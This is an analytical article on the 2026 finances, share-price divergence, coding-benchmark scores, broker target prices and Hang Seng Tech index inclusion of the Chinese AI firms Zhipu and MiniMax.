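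Zhipu also reported that its computing cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year. This is hard to reconcile with a 24.6% margin. In 2025, each yuan of API revenue cost about RMB0.81 to deliver. If the price doubles and the cost falls by 80%, the same tokens bring in RMB2 and cost RMB0.16, a margin of about 92%. Some of the improvement may have come too late to affect the first half. Subscriptions and free use may also explain part of the gap, since they take up computing power and bring in little or no extra money. If the cost and price figures reflect the whole business, the margin should be far higher in the second half.

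MiniMax's margin roughly halved in six months, from about 34% in the second half of 2025 to 17.9%. The full-year margin of 25.4% implies the 34% figure. The company's announcement shows an increase because it compares 17.9% with 12.1% a year earlier.

Analysts had expected the opposite. 张 and 陈 put the 2025 gross margin at 67% for MiniMax's platform and 5% for its consumer products, so they expected the platform's growth to raise the overall figure. If consumer products still had a 5% margin in the first half of 2026, the platform's margin was about 25%. If the platform's margin had stayed at 67%, MiniMax would have lost $29 million on consumer products before any research or marketing costs, which seems unlikely on revenue of $42.6 million. Possible reasons for the fall are that MiniMax sold a more capable model at the old prices and that its subscription, the Token Plan, grew.

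Yan Junjie, MiniMax's chief executive, said in August that the next model, M3.1, should cut the cost of producing tokens to about a third of M3's cost at launch. He planned to pass savings on through lower prices to attract more use and still expected the gross margin to improve, which requires prices to fall proportionally less than costs.

Research spending grew by much more than gross profit at both companies. Zhipu's gross profit rose by RMB156 million and its research spending by RMB537 million. MiniMax's gross profit rose by $17 million and its research spending by $173 million. As a result, Zhipu's adjusted loss grew by 12% and MiniMax's more than doubled.

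## Why did Zhipu's shares pull ahead of MiniMax's?

MiniMax was worth nearly twice as much as Zhipu after their first days of trading and was still well ahead in mid-March. By 29 May, Zhipu was worth 2.7 times as much as MiniMax. The best-supported explanation is Zhipu's report on 31 March that customers were using its models far more despite higher prices. Better technology is a weaker explanation, because the two companies' spring models scored almost the same on SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding test.

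| 2026 | Zhipu, HK$ billion | MiniMax, HK$ billion | Zhipu ÷ MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-day closes, 8 and 9 January | 58 | 107 | 0.5 |
| 12 March | 248 | 358 | 0.7 |
| About 8 April, intraday | 445 | 330 | 1.3 |
| 20 April, close | 435 | 286 | 1.5 |
| 29 May, close | 711 | 263 | 2.7 |

Most of the reversal came from Zhipu's rise. If MiniMax's shares had stayed at their 12 March price, Zhipu would still have been worth about twice as much as MiniMax by 29 May.

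### MiniMax's lead in March

The OpenClaw craze at first helped MiniMax more than Zhipu. Jiang reports in *MiniMax shares surge as OpenClaw boom fuels AI rally* that MiniMax's shares rose 24% on 9 March and another 22% on 10 March, when they closed at HK$1,220. OpenClaw supported MiniMax's models directly, and in late February MiniMax had launched MaxClaw, a cloud version of the agent. Demand from agents alone therefore cannot explain why Zhipu did better afterwards.

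MiniMax's shares reached their record on 18 March, amid several pieces of news. Alibaba's cloud business announced that it would charge 5% to 34% more for several AI computing products from April, and Baidu announced similar increases, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026). A week earlier, Tencent had raised the prices of two of its own language models by more than 400%. MiniMax also released a new model, M2.7, on 18 March. Stock News' *Hong Kong Market Midday Review* gave another reason for the rise, a project with Tencent's cloud business to run a very large number of practice environments for training agents. By midday MiniMax was up more than 12% and Zhipu more than 6%, and MiniMax's gain reached 28% in the afternoon.

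Higher cloud computing prices are mixed news for a company that sells tokens. They suggest strong demand, and a small company can raise its own prices more safely when Tencent and Alibaba are doing the same. But they also raise costs, especially for MiniMax, which rents almost all its computing power, according to *China's Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong* (Sun, 2026). Both companies' shares rose anyway, so the cloud price increases do little to explain why Zhipu's later pulled ahead.

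### The results of 31 March

Zhipu published its 2025 results on 31 March, and its shares closed up 32% at HK$915 the next day, according to Liu's *Zhipu’s Stock Soars After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* (2026). The results were worse than analysts had expected. Revenue was RMB724 million, against an average forecast of RMB756 million, and the net loss was RMB4.7 billion, against a forecast of RMB3.76 billion, according to China Daily's *Zhipu gains $14b value after AI fever override loss* (2026).

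Zhipu's news about the first quarter of 2026 was probably what pleased investors. The 83% rise in its API prices was already public, but investors didn't know how customers had responded until Zhipu reported that calls had grown by 400%. JPMorgan analyst Olivia Xu interpreted the figures at the time as a sign that customers were paying for quality and reliability.

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also gave investors a comparison, saying that the company would continue on the path of being "China's Anthropic". Its chairman, Liu Debing, expected simple tasks to become cheap or free while difficult tasks that required high reliability stayed expensive. That spring, Dolphin Research attributed the rise in Zhipu's shares to its move from on-premise projects to cloud APIs. The move had barely begun to show in the audited accounts, and Mo and Chen (2026), in *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in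 annual revenue on AI boom*, still called on-premise deployment the company's core business.

The rise on 1 April added about HK$99 billion (US$12.6 billion) to Zhipu's market value, about 50 times the ARR it had just reported. The rise almost certainly made Zhipu worth more than MiniMax, because MiniMax's share price would have had to be HK$1,301, only 2% below its record, for the two companies to be worth the same.

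A week later, on 8 April, Zhipu released GLM-5.1 for anyone to download and run. Coding Plan subscribers had had access since 27 March. Zhipu raised its prices by another 10% with the release, and its shares were up 12% that morning, according to Yicai Global (2026). They went on to reach a record HK$999, while MiniMax rose 5.4% to HK$1,053, according to Investing.com's *Zhipu, MiniMax extend rally as AI optimism persists*.

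### 13 May

Zhipu's next big jump came on 13 May, when its shares rose 36.9% and MiniMax's rose 18.5%. GMT Eight's *Hong Kong AI Stocks Surge on Anthropic Fundraising and Benchmark Results* (2026) attributes the gains to press reports that Anthropic was in talks to raise US$30–50 billion at a valuation of up to US$950 billion, and to a new ranking of coding agents by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 came first among open models, which anyone can download, and Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.7 came first overall.

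The fundraising news can explain gains in both shares, since a higher valuation for Anthropic makes other developers of language models look cheap. The ranking helped only Zhipu. If MiniMax's gain measures the effect of the Anthropic news, the ranking and everything else specific to Zhipu added a further 16% or so. The ranking's own effect was probably smaller, because investors who thought of Zhipu as China's Anthropic would have bought more Zhipu than MiniMax on the fundraising news alone.

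Zhipu's shares rose 187% between 12 March and 29 May. Without the gains of 1 April and 13 May, they would have risen about 59%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of the two days, because it removes two of the best days and keeps all the bad ones, including those in late April.

### Did Zhipu have the better coding model?

SWE-bench Pro tests whether a model can change existing software. Each task comes from the history of a real project, and the model has to add a feature so that new tests pass and the rest of the program still works. Zhipu's *GLM-5* page on GitHub gives GLM-5.1 a score of 58.4%, and MiniMax (2026) reported 56.22% for M2.7.

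The public version of the test has 731 tasks, so the gap is about 16 tasks and each score has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. Each company also tested its own model, and small differences in the set-up can affect the results. The scores are therefore not good evidence that GLM-5.1 was better at this kind of work.

The scores did make both models look very close to the best American ones. GLM-5.1 narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but trailed models from Google and OpenAI on reasoning and knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy*. Even the newer GPT-5.5 scored only 58.6%, according to Wallstreetcn.

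But SWE-bench Pro turned out to be a poor test. OpenAI had recommended it in February, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), to replace an older test whose solutions had leaked into models' training data. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the test and estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some reject correct code over details missing from the instructions, and others accept incomplete work. The best models' scores had also risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most about 70%, so the best models were probably passing some of the broken ones.

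The startup Datacurve released DeepSWE in the last week of May to try to avoid these problems. Datacurve wrote its 113 tasks from scratch, so no model can have seen the solutions in training. Epoch AI's *DeepSWE* explains that each model attempts every task four times without internet access, and that hand-written checks test what the finished program does. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the reference solutions add an average of 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro, though the instructions are less than half as long as SWE-bench Pro's.

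The *DeepSWE* scores below come from a copy of Datacurve's leaderboard. MiniMax's M3, which came out on 1 June, is included because M2.7 has no DeepSWE score.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 70% |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.4% | 18% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.2% | none |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.0% | 20% |

GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 were level on SWE-bench Pro, but GPT-5.5 led by 52 points on DeepSWE. GLM-5.1 also cost more on DeepSWE's long tasks, averaging $7.46 per task against $6.61 for GPT-5.5, or about $41 against $9 per task solved. Zhipu may therefore have had less room to raise prices for difficult work than its low price per token suggests.

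DeepSWE scores cannot show whether GLM-5.1 was better than M2.7. M3's score is too close to GLM-5.1's to rank the two models, and *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE* (2026) reports that M3 solved only 13.3% of the tasks in an independent run with one attempt per task.

DeepSWE is open to several objections. Datacurve runs every model in the same simple program, mini-swe-agent, and VentureBeat notes that this may hold back models trained to edit files with other tools. The test also leaves out widely used languages such as Java and C++, and Datacurve has a commercial interest in a test that reshuffles the rankings. *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) found that 4 of Datacurve's 113 reference solutions failed the test's own checks. It also points out that Datacurve's evidence that mini-swe-agent is fair to all models came from just ten tasks, run once each.

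Four bad tasks can change a score by at most 3.5 points. The program used to run the model could matter more, since GLM-5.1 was running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, when it was ranked on 13 May. But the program's effect would have to be enormous to explain a 52-point gap. GLM-5.1 was probably well behind GPT-5.5 on long coding jobs, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

None of this stopped the rally. DeepSWE came out too late to affect the shares in March or April, and Zhipu closed at HK$1,618 on 28 May, days after the results appeared. Newer models have since beaten these scores. According to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, by autumn a score of about 74% ranked only about ninth on a revised version of the test, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash ranked tenth, based on the company's own measurement.

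### Was it pricing power?

The timing supports the pricing-power explanation, because Zhipu's shares jumped when it reported higher prices and higher use together. But this may not show that customers were loyal to Zhipu. Other Chinese companies were raising prices too, so customers had fewer cheap alternatives. Zhipu was also short of computing power. It had apologised for unreliable service after releasing GLM-5 in February, according to Sun, and Zhang said in March that demand still exceeded supply. Any seller in that position can raise prices for a while, so stronger evidence of loyalty would be Zhipu keeping its customers at those prices once computing power is plentiful again.

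Later articles make the contrast with MiniMax look sharper than it was in the spring. MiniMax halved the price of M3 a week after launching it in June. *智谱与MiniMax两级分化！市场出现AI大模型“多空配对交易”* (张) reported on 18 June that investors were buying Zhipu and betting against MiniMax, partly because of the price cut. But the cut cannot explain why Zhipu was already far ahead in May. Until then, MiniMax had kept its prices down, and nobody knew what would happen if it raised them.

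Zhipu's higher gross margin in 2025 came from on-premise work, the business that excited investors least. Its cloud margin was well below what the Guosen analysts 张 and 陈 estimated for MiniMax's platform. Even so, commentators have also used gross margins as evidence of pricing power, as 虎嗅网 did on 9 July.

### Coding against video and companion apps

Another explanation is that investors changed their minds about which products would make money. In January, they put a higher value on MiniMax's video and companion apps, which had a global market. According to 虎嗅网's July account, investors lost enthusiasm for video after OpenAI closed its video app Sora, and from February they turned their attention to agents and coding.

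The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because MiniMax's shares did very well for weeks after attention had supposedly moved on. They nearly quadrupled between their first close and 18 March. MiniMax was also selling to programmers. It presented M2.7 mainly as a model for software engineering and office work, and only secondarily as one that could play consistent characters for entertainment.

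A better argument is that a company that builds a model into its software development may find it hard to replace, while someone bored with an AI companion can easily try another. 钛媒体's *不到半年，MiniMax与智谱身价差6000亿港元了* makes this argument, drawing on a JPMorgan summary of meetings with American investors in July. But the same summary lists customer retention among the things Zhipu still had to prove. Wallstreetcn argued on 30 June that leads in coding don't last long, because a computer can check whether code works, and any company with enough computing power can use those checks to train a rival model.

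Video is not necessarily a bad business either. Kuaishou's video model Kling took in RMB650 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than MiniMax's revenue for all of 2025. But Kuaishou can offer Kling to people who already make videos on its platform, and MiniMax has no platform of that size.

MiniMax's ARR doubled between February and late May, by which time it was higher than the last figure Zhipu had published. MiniMax's shares nevertheless fell 37% from their March high, so weak sales do not explain the fall. Investors had become willing to pay much less for each dollar of MiniMax's revenue, and no single piece of news from those weeks convincingly explains why.

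### China's Anthropic, and investors' attention

Zhipu was already being compared with Anthropic during the rally. Both companies sell coding models to businesses, and Zhipu's shares jumped on news of Anthropic's fundraising, though the effect could be very brief. Anthropic announced on 28 May that it had raised US$65 billion. Zhipu's shares jumped to a record price the next day but fell back within about half an hour. 虎嗅网 listed fading excitement about the fundraising among the causes of the drop. It also put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than US$47 billion, about 190 times Zhipu's.

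By 26 June, DoNews' *智谱VS Minimax，是Anthropic PK OpenAI的中国投影* had extended the comparison by describing MiniMax as China's OpenAI. Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI in value, but the parallel doesn't explain why the shares moved.

Wallstreetcn's June article suggests that comparisons and rankings mattered so much because the companies had little revenue and large losses. Investors needed a simple way to value them, and a place in a coding ranking was easy to understand and pass on. This explanation fits 13 May, when Zhipu's shares rose 37% alongside a ranking of a model that had been public for five weeks. It fits MiniMax less well, since its shares fell even though M2.7 had almost the same SWE-bench Pro score as Zhipu's GLM-5.1.

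Investors had some reason to expect more from Zhipu. Analysts' average forecast for its sales had risen to nearly 3.5 times its level at the start of the year, according to 张, and had overtaken the forecast for MiniMax. But Zhipu's share price had risen to more than 16 times its level over the same period, so investors were paying roughly 4.6 times as much for each yuan of expected sales as they had in January.

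## What did the brokers argue, and how did they reach their target prices?

Brokers were nearly all positive about Zhipu and MiniMax in spring 2026, but their target prices mostly followed the share prices. At the end of May, Zhipu traded 77% above the target set by CICC, an investment bank that recommended the stock. The highest MiniMax target of the spring came out in April, a month after the shares peaked.

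### How a broker sets a target price

When a broker starts covering a company, its analysts publish a full report with revenue forecasts, a rating and usually a target price, which they update as news comes in. The same rating can mean different things at different brokers. In CMB International's *Evolving into a one-stop AI platform* (2026), a report on MiniMax, "Buy" means a potential return of more than 15% over twelve months. At Guosheng Securities, it means beating a market index by more than 15% over six months, so a share can fall and still justify a Buy if the index falls far enough.

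Analysts usually value an established company on its profits. Zhipu and MiniMax had none, so brokers multiplied a revenue forecast by a price-to-sales ratio and divided the result by the number of shares.

CICC's first report on MiniMax is a simple example. Stock News' *CICC Initiates Coverage on MINIMAX-WP with "Outperform" Rating and HK$1109 Target Price* gives the ratio as 75 times 2027 sales. It prints the sales forecast as $5.98 billion, but the growth rate it quotes, 170% a year from 2024, leads to about $600 million, so the forecast must have been $598 million. The calculation is then:

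- $598 million × 75 = a market value of $44.9 billion
- $44.9 billion ÷ 313.6 million shares = $143 a share
- $143 × 7.83 = about HK$1,120 a share

Rounding and the exchange rate can explain the HK$11 difference from the published target.

Raising either the forecast or the ratio by 20% raises the target by 20%, and raising both by 20% raises it by 44%. The table below applies three ratios to five brokers' forecasts of MiniMax's 2027 revenue. Stock News' *GTHT Securities Maintains "Overweight" Rating on MINIMAX-WP* gives the GTHT Securities forecast, but also prints revenue ten times too high. Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs initiates coverage on MiniMax* (2026) gives the Goldman Sachs forecast.

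| Forecast for 2027 | Target at 50 times sales, HK$ | At 75 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTHT, $550 million | 687 | 1,030 | 1,373 |
| CICC, $598 million | 746 | 1,120 | 1,493 |
| Guosheng, $703 million | 878 | 1,316 | 1,755 |
| CMB International, $743 million | 927 | 1,391 | 1,855 |
| Goldman Sachs, $980 million | 1,223 | 1,835 | 2,447 |

Goldman expected far more revenue than CICC but had a lower target, HK$1,018, because it valued MiniMax at only about 40 times 2027 sales. Goldman also published a pessimistic valuation of $16 billion (roughly HK$400 a share) and an optimistic one of $66 billion (roughly HK$1,650 a share), depending on how much of the world market MiniMax won.

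The brokers' multiples can't be compared directly when they use different years' sales. GTHT used 186 times 2026 sales and CICC used 75 times 2027 sales, but GTHT expected revenue to grow so fast that its target was worth about 74 times 2027 sales. CMB International's 80 times 2026 sales comes to only 31 times 2027 sales.

### Where the ratios came from

Guosheng explained its choice of ratio most fully. On 16 April it compared MiniMax with Zhipu, which it put at 50 times 2027 sales, and the American software company Palantir, at 31 times, for an average of 41. It gave MiniMax a ratio of 75, citing the performance, price, speed and range of its models and the room for growth in its markets.

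Guosheng's target of HK$1,317 valued the shares at 75 times its sales forecast and was 55% above the previous day's close of HK$847.50. At 41 times sales, the same forecast would have produced a target of about HK$720, 15% below the close. The recommendation to buy therefore depended on the premium over 41 times, for which Guosheng gave reasons but no calculation.

Using Zhipu as a comparison was also somewhat circular, because Zhipu's ratio had risen sharply with its share price. CMB International also included Zhipu among the companies it compared with MiniMax. If analysts value each company against the other, a rise in one share price can justify a higher target for both without any new revenue.

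Guosheng also checked its target against distant profits. It assumed that MiniMax would eventually have revenue of $5.61 billion and keep 35% of it as profit, so the target was about 27 times that profit. Some of the assumptions are very optimistic:

- MiniMax's agent app would earn $1.8 billion a year from 3.75 million subscribers paying $40 a month. It brought in about 1% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2025.
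- The developer platform and other enterprise services would earn $2.24 billion, a figure Guosheng got by assuming that they would earn two thirds as much as the consumer products.

The check also doesn't account for how long the profits would take to arrive. Guosheng used market forecasts that run to 2033 and 2035. If the profits took eight years, MiniMax would have to be worth about $113 billion by then, or 58 times profit, to give investors who bought at the target price a return of 10% a year.

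CICC's targets for Zhipu were better supported in April than in June. An early report, summarised by GMT8 Press, set a target of HK$688, which valued the company at about 73 times CICC's 2027 sales forecast of RMB3.67 billion. On 1 April, after Zhipu's results, CICC raised the target to HK$900, based on 50 times 2027 sales, according to GMT8 Press. That implies a sales forecast of about RMB7 billion, nearly twice the earlier one. The target rose because CICC expected more revenue, even though it applied a lower multiple.

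中金在线's *中金：维持智谱(02513)“跑赢行业”评级 上调目标价至1250港元* (2026) reports that in June CICC left its forecasts almost unchanged but raised its target by 39%, from HK$900 to HK$1,250, or 67 times 2027 sales. The higher ratio alone would have taken the target to HK$1,206. CICC's reason was that Zhipu's models were improving faster than it had expected, which made it more optimistic about API sales in later years. The old target had also become awkward because the shares were at about HK$1,100, so keeping it would have meant recommending a share that CICC expected to fall by 18%.

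### The case for agents, and its limits

JPMorgan started coverage of both companies on 9 February with positive ratings but a cautious argument. According to Wallstreetcn's *China's AI Battle*, the bank expected most of the long-term profit from generative AI in China to go to large platforms, particularly Tencent and Alibaba, because they already had users and ways to charge them. It argued that independent developers could still sell to companies that did not want to depend on a potential competitor. It expected Zhipu to raise about RMB5 billion a year and MiniMax $700 million a year in outside funding in 2026 and 2027, and both to become profitable in 2029.

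It also expected running the models to overtake training them as the main computing cost. Running them would rise from 7% of Zhipu's computing costs in 2025 to 68% by 2030, and from 20% to 72% of MiniMax's over the same period. The cost of running models reduces gross margin, so prices and efficiency would matter more as use grew.

By April, brokers had evidence that agents were bringing in money. CICC pointed to Zhipu's March ARR, which was well above its expectations, and to enterprise-agent revenue, which grew 249% in 2025 to RMB165 million.

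Some of the market forecasts brokers used were much weaker evidence. Guosheng cited the research firm IDC's prediction that agents' token use would grow by 3,418% a year to 2030. Guosheng gives the starting point as 500 billion tokens for 44 billion tasks in 2025, or about 11 tokens per task. A simple question and answer takes about 300 tokens, so the growth rate is meaningless.

CMB International's June report on Zhipu cited a forecast that the whole Chinese language-model industry would have revenue of RMB101.1 billion in 2030, according to GMT8 Press' *CMB International*. The report's target price of HK$1,503.90 valued Zhipu at about HK$670 billion, nearly six times that revenue. To justify the target, Zhipu would need an enormous share of the market or a lot of revenue from abroad.

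China Merchants Securities International reportedly started coverage in May, arguing that AI agents were beginning to earn money. Searches found no reliable account of that report or of a May report by Caitong Securities, so the companies they covered, their ratings and their targets remain unconfirmed. China Merchants Securities International is easy to confuse with CMB International, a separate firm that is part of China Merchants Bank. GMT8 Press at one point calls CMB International "China Merchants International".

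JPMorgan warned on 23 April that the share prices already reflected high expectations. Wallstreetcn's *Soaring 5-8 Times Upon Listing* (2026) reports that, in the bank's view, investors were counting on each company to reach ARR of about $1 billion by the end of the year and then grow as fast as Anthropic. Zhipu reached $1 billion by early July, so the first expectation was not excessive for Zhipu.

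In June, brokers disagreed about what MiniMax's price cut meant. JPMorgan argued that demand for AI still exceeded the available computing power, so a price cut showed that a company's product was uncompetitive, according to TechNews' *AI 定價權反映競爭力 小摩升智譜目標價、降 MiniMax* (2026). It lowered MiniMax to Neutral, as 中金在线's *小摩：升智谱(02513)目标价至1,400港元 降MiniMax-W(00100)评级至“中性* (2026) reports. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a company may also cut prices to win customers when its costs are falling. Bank of America started coverage of both Zhipu and MiniMax at Buy in the same week.

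In November, JPMorgan said that demand for agents outside coding was arriving later than it had forecast, but it still recommended Zhipu, according to 智通财经's *小摩：仍看好中国AI模型板块 将智谱(02513)列为板块首选* (2026).

### Did the reports lead the shares or follow them?

The table lists the calls with known dates. "Overweight" and "Outperform" are positive ratings, like "Buy". Guosen, which issued the April rating, is Guosen Securities. The June figures also come from 新浪财经's *美银：首予智谱和MINIMAX-W“买入”评级 全球AI市场正在形成双速格局* (2026) for Bank of America, 中金在线's *招银国际：首予MiniMax-W(00100)“买入”评级 目标价为570港元* (2026) for CMB International's MiniMax target, and GMT8 Press' *Maguire* (2026) for Macquarie.

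| Date (2026) | Broker | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | JPMorgan | HK$400, Buy | HK$700, Overweight |
| 20 February | CICC | | HK$1,109, Outperform |
| Late February | GTHT | | HK$1,012, Overweight |
| 25 February | Goldman Sachs | | HK$1,018, Neutral |
| 1 April | CICC | HK$900, Outperform | |
| 10 April | Guosen | Outperform | |
| 16 April | Guosheng | | HK$1,317, Buy |
| June | CMB International | HK$1,503.90, Buy | HK$570, Buy |
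| 15 June | Bank of America | HK$1,250, Buy | HK$500, Buy |
| 15 June | JPMorgan | HK$1,400, Overweight | Neutral |
| 15 June | Macquarie | HK$1,221.40, Outperform | |
| 16 June | CICC | HK$1,250, Outperform | |

Early expectations were modest. Around the time of the listing, CITIC Securities had a target market value of HK$53.9 billion for Zhipu, according to Zhitongcaijing's *CITIC Securities*. That was only 5% above its value at the issue price.

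JPMorgan's first report on MiniMax probably moved the shares. They rose as much as 10.7% the next day, and Deep News' *JPMorgan Initiates MiniMax with Overweight Rating* attributes the gain mainly to the report. But the shares had already more than tripled from their issue price, and within two weeks they passed JPMorgan's HK$700 target.

CICC published its report on MiniMax on 20 February, but the report is a poor explanation for MiniMax's gain that day, because Zhipu's shares rose even more. MiniMax closed above CICC's target on 10 March.

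On 1 April the news clearly came first. Zhipu's shares jumped after its results and closed at HK$915, already above CICC's new HK$900 target.

Higher targets from the brokers in the table cannot explain why Zhipu's shares doubled in the month to 28 May. CICC's target was still HK$900, and JPMorgan's was only HK$950 until the bank raised it in June. The reports by China Merchants Securities International and Caitong might have helped push the shares up, but testing that would require their exact dates.

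MiniMax shares fell despite Guosheng's optimism, closing at HK$777.50 on 24 April, according to 环球网's *港股AI企业受青睐!智谱、MiniMax获多只QDII重仓,产品业绩亮眼* (2026). That was 8% below the price Guosheng had used. To reach Guosheng's target, the shares would have had to climb almost back to their March record.

Morgan Stanley's August report shows the risk of reading too much into one day's gain. 龙 reported in *摩根士丹利上调目标价近72%，智谱涨超4%* that the bank raised its Zhipu target from about HK$990 to HK$1,700 after the shares had risen more than 37% in five trading days. Zhipu gained more than 4% during trading that day, while MiniMax gained 4.8% even though Morgan Stanley had cut its target in the same report.

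### Brokers with business ties to the companies

CICC had worked on Zhipu's offering and supported the share price on the first day of trading. CMB International disclosed in its report on MiniMax that, within the previous twelve months, it or its affiliates had an investment banking relationship with the companies covered. Its analysts certified that their pay did not depend on the views in the report.

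A bank that earns fees from a company, or hopes to, has a reason not to publish a low target price. MiniMax's plan for a second listing in mainland China gave banks another reason to stay on good terms with it.

The targets show no clear effect of these ties. CICC's June target for Zhipu was the same as Bank of America's and below JPMorgan's. CMB International's target for Zhipu was the highest in the table, but its MiniMax target was only HK$70 above Bank of America's. This comparison would miss a bias that all the brokers shared. There is some reason to suspect one, because the table has no Sell ratings and only two Neutral ratings, both for MiniMax.

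### How the forecasts and targets turned out

Guosheng published a forecast for the first half of 2026, which makes it possible to test its revenue forecast separately from its ratio.

| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | Guosheng's April forecast | Reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $84 million | $116.6 million |
| Platform and enterprise services | $38 million | $73.9 million |
| Consumer products | $46 million | $42.6 million |
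| Gross margin | 26% | 17.9% |
| Adjusted loss | $232 million | $293.0 million |

MiniMax's revenue was 39% higher than Guosheng had expected, because Guosheng badly underestimated the platform. Yet by about 10 June, MiniMax's shares had fallen to roughly HK$464, based on the market value in CMB International's report. That price valued the company at only about 25 times CMB International's forecast for 2027 sales. Guosheng's target was far too high for June because investors would no longer pay close to 75 times sales. The lower margin and larger loss suggest investors had some reason to be more cautious.

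The June targets for Zhipu soon looked too low. GMT8 Press' *Guolian Securities* (2026) reports that at the close on 17 June, Zhipu's market value was 85 times the broker Guolian Minsheng's 2027 sales forecast of RMB7.5 billion. That implies a share price of roughly HK$1,600, well above the HK$1,250 target CICC had published a day earlier.

In August, CMB International raised its target for MiniMax only from HK$570 to HK$580, although it calculated that half-year revenue had beaten the market forecast by 17%, according to 中金在线's *大行评级丨招银国际：上调MiniMax目标价至580港元，商业化势头强劲* (2026). Morgan Stanley's target was HK$900, even after the cut that month.

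## Why did index inclusion and scarce shares matter?

In spring 2026 only about one in twenty of each company's shares could be traded, so fairly small orders could move the price sharply. Zhipu and MiniMax joined the Hang Seng Tech Index on 8 June, and funds that copy the index had to buy them, but those funds needed less than US$0.5 billion of shares. Hopes of much larger purchases by mainland Chinese investors probably did more to raise the share prices in late May. By 8 June, both shares were well below their late-May prices.

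### How the index chooses and weights its members

When the index began in 2020, Caproasia reported that a company needed a business in a field such as the internet, cloud computing or e-commerce to qualify. It also had to pass a screen covering its use of technology, research spending and revenue growth. The 30 largest companies that passed became members.

Size here means average market value. Hang Seng Indexes Company's *Index Methodology General Guide For Managing the Hang Seng Family of Indexes* (2022) bases the average on the past 12 month-ends, or on the month-ends since listing for a newer company. For Zhipu and MiniMax, those were the ends of January, February and March.

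The index company reviews the membership every quarter, using data up to the end of March, June, September or December. It announces the result within eight weeks and the changes take effect later, so a newly listed company can wait months to join. According to Tiger Brokers' *Hang Seng Index Quarterly Review Results Announced* (2026), the February review used data up to 31 December 2025, about a week before the two companies listed, and left the index unchanged. The next review was the first that could admit them.

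Charltons' *Hong Kong Launches Hang Seng TECH Index* explains that a newly listed company can join the index early if its market value at its first close would place it among the ten largest members. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax joined this way, and their later gains made no difference because the rule uses only the market value at the first close.

Once a company is in, its weight depends on the shares that the public can trade:

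- Weight = price × issued shares × free-float factor × capping factor ÷ the same total for all members

The free-float factor is a number between 0 and 1. A company worth HK$700 billion with a factor of 0.05 counts as HK$35 billion. A company worth HK$50 billion with a factor of 0.8 counts as HK$40 billion, so it gets the larger weight. The capping factor limits the weight of the largest members.

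This is why Zhipu entered with a weight of only 0.53% and MiniMax with 0.36%. They were big enough to push two software companies, Kingdee and Kingsoft, out of the top 30 and replace them in the index, but those companies had larger weights of 0.70% and 0.67%, according to CICC.

The index company has since changed the rules. The index will grow to 50 members on 7 December 2026, with ten places reserved for companies with fast-growing revenue, partly so that young companies can join sooner. 每经网's *恒生科技指数将迎六大调整* (2026) reports that these places require revenue of at least HK$500 million in each of the last two financial years. Zhipu and MiniMax could not have used this route in the spring, because both were well short of that in 2024. The two companies will also join the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index on 7 December, according to 新华财经's *12月7日起恒生科技指数迎大调整 恒生科技指数成分股扩容至50只* (2026).

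### Why index funds had to buy, and how much

A passive fund is meant to match the return of an index. If the index includes Zhipu and the fund doesn't hold it, their returns differ whenever Zhipu's price moves. The fund's manager therefore buys the stock close to when it joins the index, whatever the price. In June, a HK$10 billion fund tracking the Hang Seng Tech Index had to buy about HK$53 million of Zhipu shares and HK$36 million of MiniMax shares, and sell HK$137 million of Kingdee and Kingsoft shares.

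After that, the fund rarely needs to trade the share, because the value of its holding rises and falls with the share's weight in the index. The fund has to buy more if the index company raises the free-float factor, for example after a lock-up ends.

CICC estimated the total by multiplying each stock's weight by the US$52 billion it counted in funds tracking the index, which gave about US$280 million for Zhipu and US$190 million for MiniMax. The estimate may be too high. The index company put the money tracking the index at US$37.1 billion at the end of September, and using that figure would lower the combined estimate from US$470 million to about US$330 million. However, the two counts may cover different products, and the market moved between them.

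The market could easily absorb either amount. CICC calculated that the purchases equalled 1.2 days of normal trading in Zhipu and 0.9 days in MiniMax. Shares of the departing companies were much harder to absorb, with sales equal to 9.7 days of trading for Kingsoft and 7.6 for Kingdee. If forced trading by index funds was enough to move prices sharply, Kingsoft's and Kingdee's share prices should have moved the most.

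The problem can be serious for less popular shares. In October, the index company's officials gave the example of a new member with a weight of 0.06%, which would attract about US$22 million (HK$170 million) of index money. Daily trading in the shares of a typical small Hong Kong technology company was HK$35 million in September, so the funds would need to buy the equivalent of about five days' trading.

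### From the forecasts to 8 June

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Morgan Stanley forecasts index-fund purchases of US$1.25–1.75 billion |
| 22 May, during trading | Zhipu rises as much as 26.2% and MiniMax nearly 17% |
| 22 May, after the close | The index company announces that both will join |
| 5 June, after the close | The index changes |
| 8 June | First day of trading as members |

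Morgan Stanley's estimate is about three times CICC's, but the two measure different things. Wu's *Hong Kong’s Hang Seng Tech Index welcomes MiniMax, Zhipu in AI milestone* reports that the bank expected Zhipu and MiniMax to make up 5% to 7% of the index eventually. Some of the coverage left out "eventually". GMT Eight's *Retreat of Short Sellers Opens Valuation Window for Hong Kong’s AI Leaders* (2026) presented 5% to 7% as the weight the companies would have on 8 June.

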